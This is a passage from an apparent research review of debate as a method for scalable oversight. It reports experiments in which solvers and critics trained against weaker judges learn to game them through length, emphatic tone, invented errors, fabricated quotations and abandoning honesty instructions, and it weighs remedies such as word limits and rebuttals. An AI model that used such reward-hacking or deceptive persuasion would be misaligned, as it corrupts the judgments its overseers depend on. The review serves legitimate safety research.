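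Word limits also kept debaters from gaining an advantage through length. Khan and colleagues initially couldn't tell whether a new prompt had made arguments better or only longer, so they held a tournament between debaters writing about 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, preferred the longer speeches. In the main experiments they asked for 100 words and rejected speeches under 70 or over 150. The rise in accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of what a debater free to lie could do with unlimited length.

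The debaters had also been trained by their developers to be honest, and they often conceded when they had the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this by choosing more defensible wrong answers and changing the prompts. They and Kenton and colleagues both warn that the results might not apply to models without honesty training. Finally, the debaters were only modestly optimised to persuade. Khan and colleagues found little further gain in persuasiveness beyond best-of-16, and Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of preference training on a small model. Reinforcement learning can optimise debaters much further.

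### Persuading without an opponent

Selection instead lowered judge accuracy when the judge heard from a lone consultant. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, best-of-N helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The researchers think ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection could improve arguments for wrong answers more, including by picking deceptive approaches the models would otherwise rarely have used. Debaters with the wrong answer had the same room to improve, but selection did not give them an advantage over debaters with the right one.

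*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. In 74% of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get a consultant defending the wrong answer to reveal key evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to quote.

When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants, the judge went from accepting 36% of their cases to about half, without becoming more accurate. The consultants also grew repetitive, and by the end 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first. An untrained GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with the training judge about which debaters were most persuasive (correlation 0.98), but much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants learned tricks specific to the training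 judge.

Making consultants defend wrong answers might seem unfair, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have given itself. Judges were about equally likely to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. In debates where one side had chosen its answer this way, judges accepted wrong choices much less often than with a consultant, but they also accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

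*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how selecting persuasive replies affects their accuracy in a much larger experiment, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that were trying to change their minds. In some conversations, the model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and a scorer trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one most likely to shift the person's opinion. With two open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion was much smaller, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike and there was less to gain by choosing among them.

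Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence had a larger effect. It was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it lowered the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each additional factual claim in a conversation. The number of errors rose with the number of claims, which raises the question of whether the errors contributed to the persuasion.

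Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. When they told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable effect beyond adding to the total number of claims. So lying may help a speaker only once it has run out of true things to say. That would fit the argument that a dishonest debater can more easily make long arguments, but it would also limit the advantage when there are enough true points to make.

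These conversations had no opponent, and they differed from a debate in other ways too. The issues were matters of political opinion with no correct verdict, so "accuracy" meant the share of the model's claims that were true. In a debate about a factual question, the judge could still choose the right answer even if both sides made false claims. The scorer also rewarded any shift of opinion, whereas a debater has to persuade the judge more than its opponent does, and the opponent can use the debater's false claims against it.

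### Selecting solutions, with and without a critic

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied stronger selection to tasks in which the model has to produce an answer rather than defend one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a *proposer* that wrote programs, solved visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 or wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers knew which solutions were correct and measured how often the selected one was. This differs from judge accuracy, because a judge that makes mistakes can still improve the proposer.

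For each question they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, at a cost of about $500. They could then simulate any amount of selection by using the formula given earlier to recalculate the odds of choosing each item. In the version with a critic, they calculated each solution's score against the critiques that hurt it most, then had the proposer choose the solution with the highest score. They instructed the critic never to concede, so it attacked correct solutions too.

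On ten coding questions without a critic, picking the judge's favourite of 20 solutions instead of using a single sample made the judge more likely to approve the proposer's solution, but the solution was less likely to be correct. The judge must therefore have given its highest scores to solutions that were worse than the average one in the pool. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so choosing what a weak judge likes does not always lower accuracy.

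Adding a critic removed the effect on the coding questions. The judge approved fewer solutions, and more of them were correct. The critic had a similar effect on the Lean proofs. Giving the lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used did not help as much as the critic on the coding questions or the puzzles, but it helped more on the proofs.

Choosing the critiques that most damaged a solution was not significantly better than using an ordinary critic. This matters for the exploitation gap because both sides would improve together in debate training, and here an untrained critic was almost as good as a selected one. According to the post, the method cannot detect small effects, since heavy selection relies on only a few of the 50 samples. Selection on the proposer's side may also have been too weak to defeat an ordinary critic. A follow-up comment on the post suggests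 that extra critiques helped mostly by averaging out noise in the judge's scores.

Selecting the critic did matter on some questions. It helped on five of the coding questions because the chosen critiques more often included a specific input that made the program fail. It hurt on another question, where even the best critic could not find such an input.

In one of the successful examples, the program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a network. In the simplest test case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row, and the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique claimed that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

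The true answer is 5, because the first step always takes the walker to one end, and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more steps on average. The strong critique was right that the program was wrong, but the number that convinced the judge was also wrong. Selection had favoured a critique that looked like a decisive counterexample, and a critic that invented such a number for a correct program might be just as convincing. In these experiments, the proposer could answer such a claim only when there was a rebuttal round.

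These results come from 28 questions chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually got them wrong, though the trends were similar on 30 others chosen at random. Training could teach a model a trick that works on the judge across all questions, but this method can't show whether that would happen because it selects solutions separately for each question.

### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic helps, compared with a proposer arguing for its own answer alone. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right, on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They didn't select or train for persuasiveness, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer.

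The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves every answer scores badly, even when most answers are right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge checked the answer itself, without a critic | Judge checked the answer itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
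| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

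In the three pairs that benefited, the critic mostly made the judge accept fewer wrong answers, cutting the share it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right answers the judge rejected hardly changed. Without a critic, hearing the proposer argue made judges more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Training without an opponent to cancel this bias would reward wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception among the judges. It tended to reject right answers when it saw them without any argument, and the critic helped it accept more of them.

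Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from five critic-judge pairs, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge alone, and the judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the study can't show which matters more. None of the critics had been trained to win. Such training might help a critic find more real errors, or it might make the critic better at raising objections that a judge who doesn't check will accept.

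## Reinforcement learning against a fixed, weaker judge

Most of the 2026 experiments that trained debaters with reinforcement learning used a *solver* and a *critic* instead of assigning two models opposite answers. The solver answers a question, as the proposer did in the selection experiments. The critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. A less capable judge, which never changes, then decides whether the solution is right.

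The solver's reward is the judge's approval, scored from 0 to 1, and the critic's reward is 1 minus that score. When training ends, the developers keep only the solver's first answer. In a post about their 2026 study of debate training at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers.

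### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where an answer checker supplied the reward.

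One model played both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. It could reason privately before it wrote, and the judge saw only the visible text. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the share of votes for the solver became the solver's reward. At each training step, the algorithm picked one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed and had the model write several versions of the chosen turn. It then played the debate to the end from each version to see which did best.

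The researchers scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which, like macro-F1, marks down a judge that approves everything. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge approves, *b* the wrong ones it approves, *c* the right ones it rejects and *d* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. The researchers took a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking.

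| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the solver on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the lone solver and the answer checker. The gain is small (2.1 points) and rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They admit this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

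The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell along with the solver's accuracy. With a critic, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so keeping it there matters more to them than two extra points. Debate was slower, partly because only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable.

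The researchers also paired solvers and critics from slightly different points in training to see whether each was still improving. The critic improved during roughly the first quarter of training and the solver during the first 40%, but neither improved consistently after that. The judge may have stayed reliable partly because the critic had stopped learning, so a critic that kept learning might still find a way to exploit it.

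### A solver with nobody to contradict it

The lone solver learned ways to win that had little to do with mathematics. It took shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone, sometimes declared the problem faulty, and wrote passages as if it were the judge or an opponent. These passages appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

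In one problem that fooled the judge, a boss puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Any subset of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile, so the solver answered 2⁷, or 128. The judge repeated this reasoning and approved the answer. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all subsets gives 704.

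The DeepMind results suggest that training teaches a model tricks that work on every question, which best-of-N experiments couldn't show. When an answer checker supplied the reward, the model did much better on the problems it trained on than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward, and this contrast grew when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. The researchers suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to a question, while a judge's weaknesses may be the same on all of them. A model could then learn to exploit the judge on a small number of problems and do the same on the rest.

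Wen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings provide the reward, can also teach models to produce convincing but factually flawed answers. Kenton and colleagues cite this result as an earlier example of the problem. Wen and colleagues' training had no critic to point out the flaws.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school arithmetic problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Preference training made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy to about 21% and left many wrong answers that it could accept as judge. After two rounds of training, its approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. Approval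 did not inflate when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the inflation.

The approval rate depends on three numbers:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

The approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, which happens when the judge approves everything. That limit was 0.79 here, and the gap reached 0.74. When the same model could reason step by step, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap was only 0.09. A judge that never sees a critic is therefore most vulnerable on problems that the solver often gets wrong.

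The trained model's wrong answers also fooled judges that had no part in the training. A Gemma model accepted 76% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 92% of those it gave afterwards. For a larger Qwen model, the rate rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring three models from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained had seemed to learn tricks specific to one judge, but many of these errors looked plausible to several judges.

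On a sample of 128 problems, Zhou found that the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one presented. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems. The method would be less useful for a judge like DeepMind's, which solved about two-thirds of its problems, because a judge that commits to a wrong answer will reject the right one. On programming tasks, the method made Zhou's smallest judge worse.

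More capable judges can be fooled too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with judges that reasoned before deciding produced better models than training with judges that didn't. But with enough training, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could still find patterns that fooled much stronger judges such as GPT-4.1.

### A critic without a word limit

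A critic reduces this problem but can exploit the judge itself. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked. Its critiques became much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Their post adds that the solver's accuracy collapsed, but gives no accuracy figures, so the size and speed of the collapse are unclear. They conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training without restrictions on the players will probably lead to judge hacking.

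They limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning or the solver's solution. Training curves and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. With 150 words, the critic turned to emphatic language and formatting and sometimes dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. The contest model predicts this shift from length to tone.

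A short critique can still be effective. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. The product shrinks as the quantities move apart, so the solver needed to know how far apart they could get. It used the most extreme value allowed by a condition that every possible pair must meet, and got about 15.86. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no actual numbers reach this extreme. The judge worked through the equation, agreed and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the solver's answer that the error would have been easy to miss.

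In another debate the solution was correct, but the critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. In both debates the judge could check the disputed point.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and that the judge might then miss it. They did not measure how many sound objections the word limits kept out. The critic also has another advantage, which a word limit doesn't affect. It reads the solution before it writes, so it can adapt its attack, while the solver has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

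### Why the critic's victories fall on correct answers

In a debate between two assigned answers, a judge's preference for longer text does harm only if the false side has the longer text more often than the true side. In a game between a solver and a critic, the roles alone can produce that difference. The critic always argues that the solver's answer is wrong, so the critic's side is false whenever that answer is right. If the critic always has the longer text, the share of debates in which length favours the false side, *q*, equals the solver's accuracy.

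The earlier judge with the 10-point length bonus would then be 70% accurate when the solver is right half the time, about 65% when the solver is right 73% of the time, and 62% when the solver is right 90% of the time. The judge's accuracy falls as the solver improves, even though neither the judge nor the critic has changed. A bias that was unrelated to the truth now produces errors that are correlated with it.

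If the critic wins every debate against a solver that is right 73% of the time, the judge rejects every answer, including the correct ones, and is right only 27% of the time. Because its verdict is always "wrong", it carries no information. In the MCC formula, *a* and *b* are both zero, so the numerator is zero, and by convention the judge scores 0. The solver then gets no reward whatever it writes, so the reward doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones.

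Before that point, the solver can still learn from the judge's verdicts. Suppose that without any bias the log-odds of approval are +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and that the critic's style subtracts *g* from both. The solver is right 73% of the time.

| Critic's advantage, *g* | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Gain from being right | Judge's accuracy | Judge's MCC |
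|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 73% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 22 points | 45% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 30% | 0.10 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 27% | 0 |

When *g* is 2, the judge does worse than a coin toss, and almost 98% of its errors are rejections of right solutions. But a right solution still earns 22 points more than a wrong one on average. Training algorithms often compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the higher-scoring ones. This would still push the solver towards right answers, even though all the rewards are low.

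At *g* = 4, this signal is nearly gone. If the judge votes eight times independently, a right solution gets no votes in 68% of debates and a wrong one gets none in 95%, so most comparisons between a right and a wrong solution are ties at zero.

A lone solver creates the opposite pattern. It always argues that its answer is right, so the judge's errors are approvals of wrong answers. In that case, Zhou's ceiling on the gap between the judge's approval rate and the solver's accuracy, 1 − accuracy, shrinks as the solver improves. With a dominant critic, the approval rate can fall below the solver's accuracy by as much as the accuracy itself, so the possible harm grows as the solver improves.

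### Better solutions from a worse judge

The judge was also misled while the solver improved in another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both solver and critic on competition problems from the MATH data set. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the game, the critic spoke once, after the solution. In another, the solver replied to the critique and the critic then spoke again.

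The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the small judge, both versions of debate produced a more accurate solver than training alone did, but a less accurate one than training on verified answers. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive terms, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer game, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then reversed its position in the last speech, when the solver could no longer answer. The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for a rejection and gave it the last word. With the solver's own model as judge, the same pattern developed more slowly and was less severe.

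These accuracy curves are weak evidence that debate beats a lone solver, because they came from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the solver's. The exploitation of the judge is better established, since it appeared in both the verdicts and the transcripts. Accuracy may be all that matters to a developer who will discard the critic. But the table above shows that a rising exploitation gap eventually eliminates the signal, and a run of about 100 steps may be too short for that to happen.

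### When the judge cannot check the mathematics

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge faster than the standard one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which studies models training against fixed judges with no reference answers, reports a similar trend within one family of models, but its comparisons between solvers of different sizes gave mixed results.

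Adding a critic helped, but the critic mostly bluffed. It made false claims about what the solver had written, or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and this easily swayed the judge. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy. With a reply, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that the standard judge had reached without one. Its MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, which suggests to the researchers that the speed of the decline matters more than the starting level. The solver used emphatic formatting and accused the critic, much as the critic had done, but the judge's verdicts dealt with the mathematics again. The reply may have helped because the solver was well placed to deny false claims about its own text.

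The same reply did not help the standard judge in preliminary runs, apparently because that judge was already doing well without it. Debates without training gave similar results. In Elasky and colleagues' code and puzzle experiments, described in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rounds hardly changed the judge's score. They warn that replies might still be valuable in training, and the reply did help in training with the weakened judge.

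### Telling a critic to be honest

In the critic's usual prompt, Kenton and colleagues told it that its main duty was to the truth, that it should confirm the solution if it was correct, and that misleading the judge would count as failure. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same as a critic prompted to make the strongest possible case against the solution.

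A critic that confirms a correct solution earns close to nothing, because the judge then gives the solver nearly all the votes. A critic that raises a weak objection and wins one vote in ten earns a reward of 0.1. Over many debates, this small difference is enough to train the critic to stop conceding. On correct solutions, the trained critic often quibbled about ambiguities in the question instead, which seldom won a majority but sometimes earned a fraction of the reward.

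When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the error, its accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to a peak similar to that of an ordinary solver, apparently because solving the problem properly was the easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because this worked on that judge and so was rewarded. The judge's performance suffered, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic, as in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

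The researchers then held the solver fixed and tried two new rewards for the critic, both based on the known answers. A critic rewarded for correctly deciding whether a solution was right learned to do this reasonably well. A critic rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether to approve or reject the solution, improved only slowly.

The model could therefore learn to recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway. The critic in ordinary debate won easily as soon as it had room to write. They note that the two kinds of reward aren't directly comparable, but this is the closest they came to measuring how hard it is to win with the truth, and it was much harder than winning by always objecting. Developers also couldn't use the reward for winning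 with the truth on questions whose answers they don't know.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to counter obfuscated arguments. A *prover* makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. An *estimator* estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover picks one to examine further, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. This repeats until a claim is simple enough for a reliable checker to judge.

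Guan and Hou used questions about long stories and started with a model of only 1 billion parameters as both prover and estimator. After each round of debates, they trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). An estimator that always assigns 50% scores 0.25. Every fifth round, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning.

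Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the untrained model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In one transcript, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% although it could read the story.

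According to the abstract, the agents found strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative ones. The reported results support only the second description, and even that may overstate what happened, since a prover that hardly changed can't have learned a strategy. Guan and Hou say they recorded no measure of obfuscation and that their setup failed to learn even without an adversary. Their view that the failure is structural, not a matter of scale, is also in tension with the limitations they list, which include small models, shallow debates and limited computing power.

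This experiment also used a different judge from the others. A much larger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the checker at the end of each debate, and its verdicts were still noisy. The failure shows that rewards designed with good theoretical properties can be too noisy to learn from, but not whether a dishonest prover would gain more than an honest one.

### Why the results differ

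Debate protected the judge in the DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, while the critic misled the judge in the study by Wells and colleagues. These results are compatible, because the critic did the same thing in both studies when it had the space. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens a turn, which is several hundred words, while Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Before they imposed that limit, their critic had also won almost every time.

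The tasks also differed in how much the models had left to learn. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and that the judge was already good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by restricting its reasoning. When the solver is nearly always right, the critic has few real errors to point out, so it earns reward mainly by exaggerating. On the harder DeepMind problems, both the solver and the critic had skills to learn, and sound objections could win often enough to be worth learning to make.

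The judges also differed. DeepMind's standard judge could work through a disputed step, but it lost that protection when the researchers removed its reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B was more like the weakened judge and gave in to emphatic language. This fits Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis that a critic helps only a judge who checks the critic's claims.

The results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. In the best-of-N experiments, an ordinary critic did about as well as one selected for damaging critiques. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the solver did no better with a fixed critic than with none. This may be because best-of-N only selects among solutions the model can already write, whereas a solver in training has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. If so, a fixed critic has the same weakness as a fixed judge. No single experiment has yet varied the word limit,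 the judge's strength and the critic's training separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

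## Limits, rebuttals and other protocol changes that reduce the advantage

Word limits and replies are two of many ways to shrink a dishonest debater's advantage. In the contest model, that advantage depends on how much style each debater uses, how much the judge likes it (b) and how much it costs each side (cH and cD). A protocol can change any of these, as well as who speaks and what the judge has to decide.

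| Remedy | What it changes | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | The favoured feature | Length | Tone, invented detail |
| Fixed format | The favoured feature | Layout | Whatever fills the format |
| Rewriting both sides in one style | The favoured feature | Wording and tone | Invented facts |
| Subtracting a measured preference | The judge | The feature as measured | New forms of it, other features |
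| Retraining on new debates | The judge | Tricks the debaters already use | Tricks they find next |
| Checkable quotations | The cost of lying | Invented sources | Misleading selection |
| Cross-examination | The cost of lying | Vague or shifting claims | Consistent false stories |
| Penalty for exposed falsehoods | The cost of lying | Lies the opponent can expose | Lies nobody can expose, false accusations |
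| Swapping the speaking order | The rules | Position | Style and lying |
| A reply | The rules | False claims about the other side's words | The advantage of speaking last |

### Limits, formats and rewriting

Each cap limits only one feature. Suppose the judge likes length and emphatic tone equally (b = 1 for each), and the cost parameter for each is 0.5 for the honest debater and 0.125 for the dishonest one. With no limits, the contest model gives an accuracy of 24%. Capping length at 0.3 units raises it to 39%, the same as when length was the only feature and was uncapped. Accuracy returns to 73% only if the designer also caps tone, which is much harder to measure than length.

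A fixed format limits several features at once. Kenton and colleagues had a solver with no critic write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run without a critic and then fell quickly. They suspect that following the format left the model less capacity for mathematics. The experiment had no opponent, so it doesn't show how constraining both sides' format would affect a debate.

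A third model could also rewrite both speeches in one plain style before the judge reads them. This would remove differences in tone, but an invented receipt would still read just like a real one. If the rewriter keeps statements such as "I am 70% sure", the honest debater is still at a disadvantage against a liar who claims 95%. If it deletes every statement of confidence, that disadvantage disappears, but the judge loses a clue to how strong the honest side's evidence is.

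### Correcting the judge

If designers know how much a judge likes a feature, they can subtract its effect from the verdict without knowing which debater is honest. They measure how much more of the feature one debater's speech has than the other's, multiply the difference by their estimate of b, and subtract the result from the judge's log-odds for that debater.

The estimate of b doesn't have to be exact. If the true b is 1 and the estimate is 0.6, a bias of 0.4 remains. With the unequal costs of 0.5 and 0.125, accuracy is then 69%, close to the 73% of a judge with no bias, because the equilibrium depends on the square of the bias. Overestimating b does no harm in the model, since both debaters stop using style. In practice, overestimating a bias towards length could do harm, because a penalty on long speeches also penalises evidence.

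The bigger risk is that the estimate, which comes from ordinary text, is too low for trained debaters. If training finds a kind of padding that sways the judge twice as much (b = 2), the same correction leaves a bias of 1.4, and accuracy falls to 24%.

Designers could instead retrain the judge on debates between trained debaters, so that it learns from the kind of arguments it will see. Retraining requires questions with known answers, and the debaters keep adapting to the new judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than retraining the judge to keep working as models become more capable, because debate uses the model itself to help the judge. Their experiments kept the judge fixed, so they don't compare the two approaches.

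Showing the judge two answers side by side cancels only the preferences that apply equally to both, and training then reinforces whatever difference wins. Kenton and colleagues tested such comparisons without a critic, using two of the solver's own solutions to each problem. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

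### Making lies cost more

A remedy that makes false material harder to use raises cD, the dishonest debater's cost of producing style. If cD rises from 0.125 to 0.25 while the honest debater's cost stays at 0.5, the judge's accuracy rises from 39% to 63%. The judge then does better than chance, even though the dishonest debater's cost is still half the honest debater's.

Checkable quotations reduce the advantage when there is a text to check them against. In the runs with the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up direct quotations from the solution, even though the judge could see the solution. A simple text-matching program, like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories, could have flagged these, but it could not have settled the critic's other frequent claim, that the solver had misread the question.

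How well a penalty for exposed falsehoods works depends on how often opponents expose them. In the museum example, an invented receipt adds 3 to the dishonest side's log-odds if the judge believes it and subtracts 2 if the opponent exposes it. Inventing one helps that side on average unless the opponent exposes it at least 60% of the time. Raising the penalty from 2 to 12 would lower that threshold to 20%.

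But heavy penalties also reward false accusations. If the judge wrongly upholds 5% of accusations against true statements, each accusation lowers the honest debater's score by 0.6 points on average. A dishonest opponent that challenges ten true statements would lower it by 6 points on average, more than the 4 points the honest debater's whole case earned. A penalty for failed accusations would discourage this, but only if the judge recognised that the accusations were false.

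### When a little checking makes things worse

Letting a judge check a few facts can also backfire. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three invented worlds three times. The judge had not read the descriptions of these worlds, but could ask a helper model that had read them whether the text supported a statement. The helper could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

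| Questions the judge could ask | False answer won, 70B judge | False answer won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

With one question allowed, the larger judge's errors rose from 6 in 318 debates to 28, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller judge's increases are less certain.

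The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without asking questions but wrong when it could question a helper. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the helper called it false. In one, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the helper should have replied "not addressed", but it said no. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and took the helper's confirmation as a sign that this debater was right.

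A better helper would fix the first problem. The second is more worrying for training, because a debater could learn to plant true, irrelevant statements for the judge to check. These debaters had no such training, so the experiment doesn't show how much a trained debater could gain this way. Letting the opponent choose which statement to check might help, since an honest opponent has a reason to pick a false one.

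### Changing who speaks and when

Designers can easily deal with a judge's bias towards one speaking position by drawing the order by lot, or by judging each debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts. Neither method removes a liar's advantage in style, which doesn't depend on the order.

In a game between a solver and a critic, the solver has to go first, because the critic needs a solution to criticise. Letting the solver reply allows it to correct false claims about its solution, as it did for DeepMind's weakened judge, but also gives it the last word. A second speech for the critic gives the last word back to the critic, and the critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this did no better than having no critic, and possibly worse.

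### Giving each side the same budget

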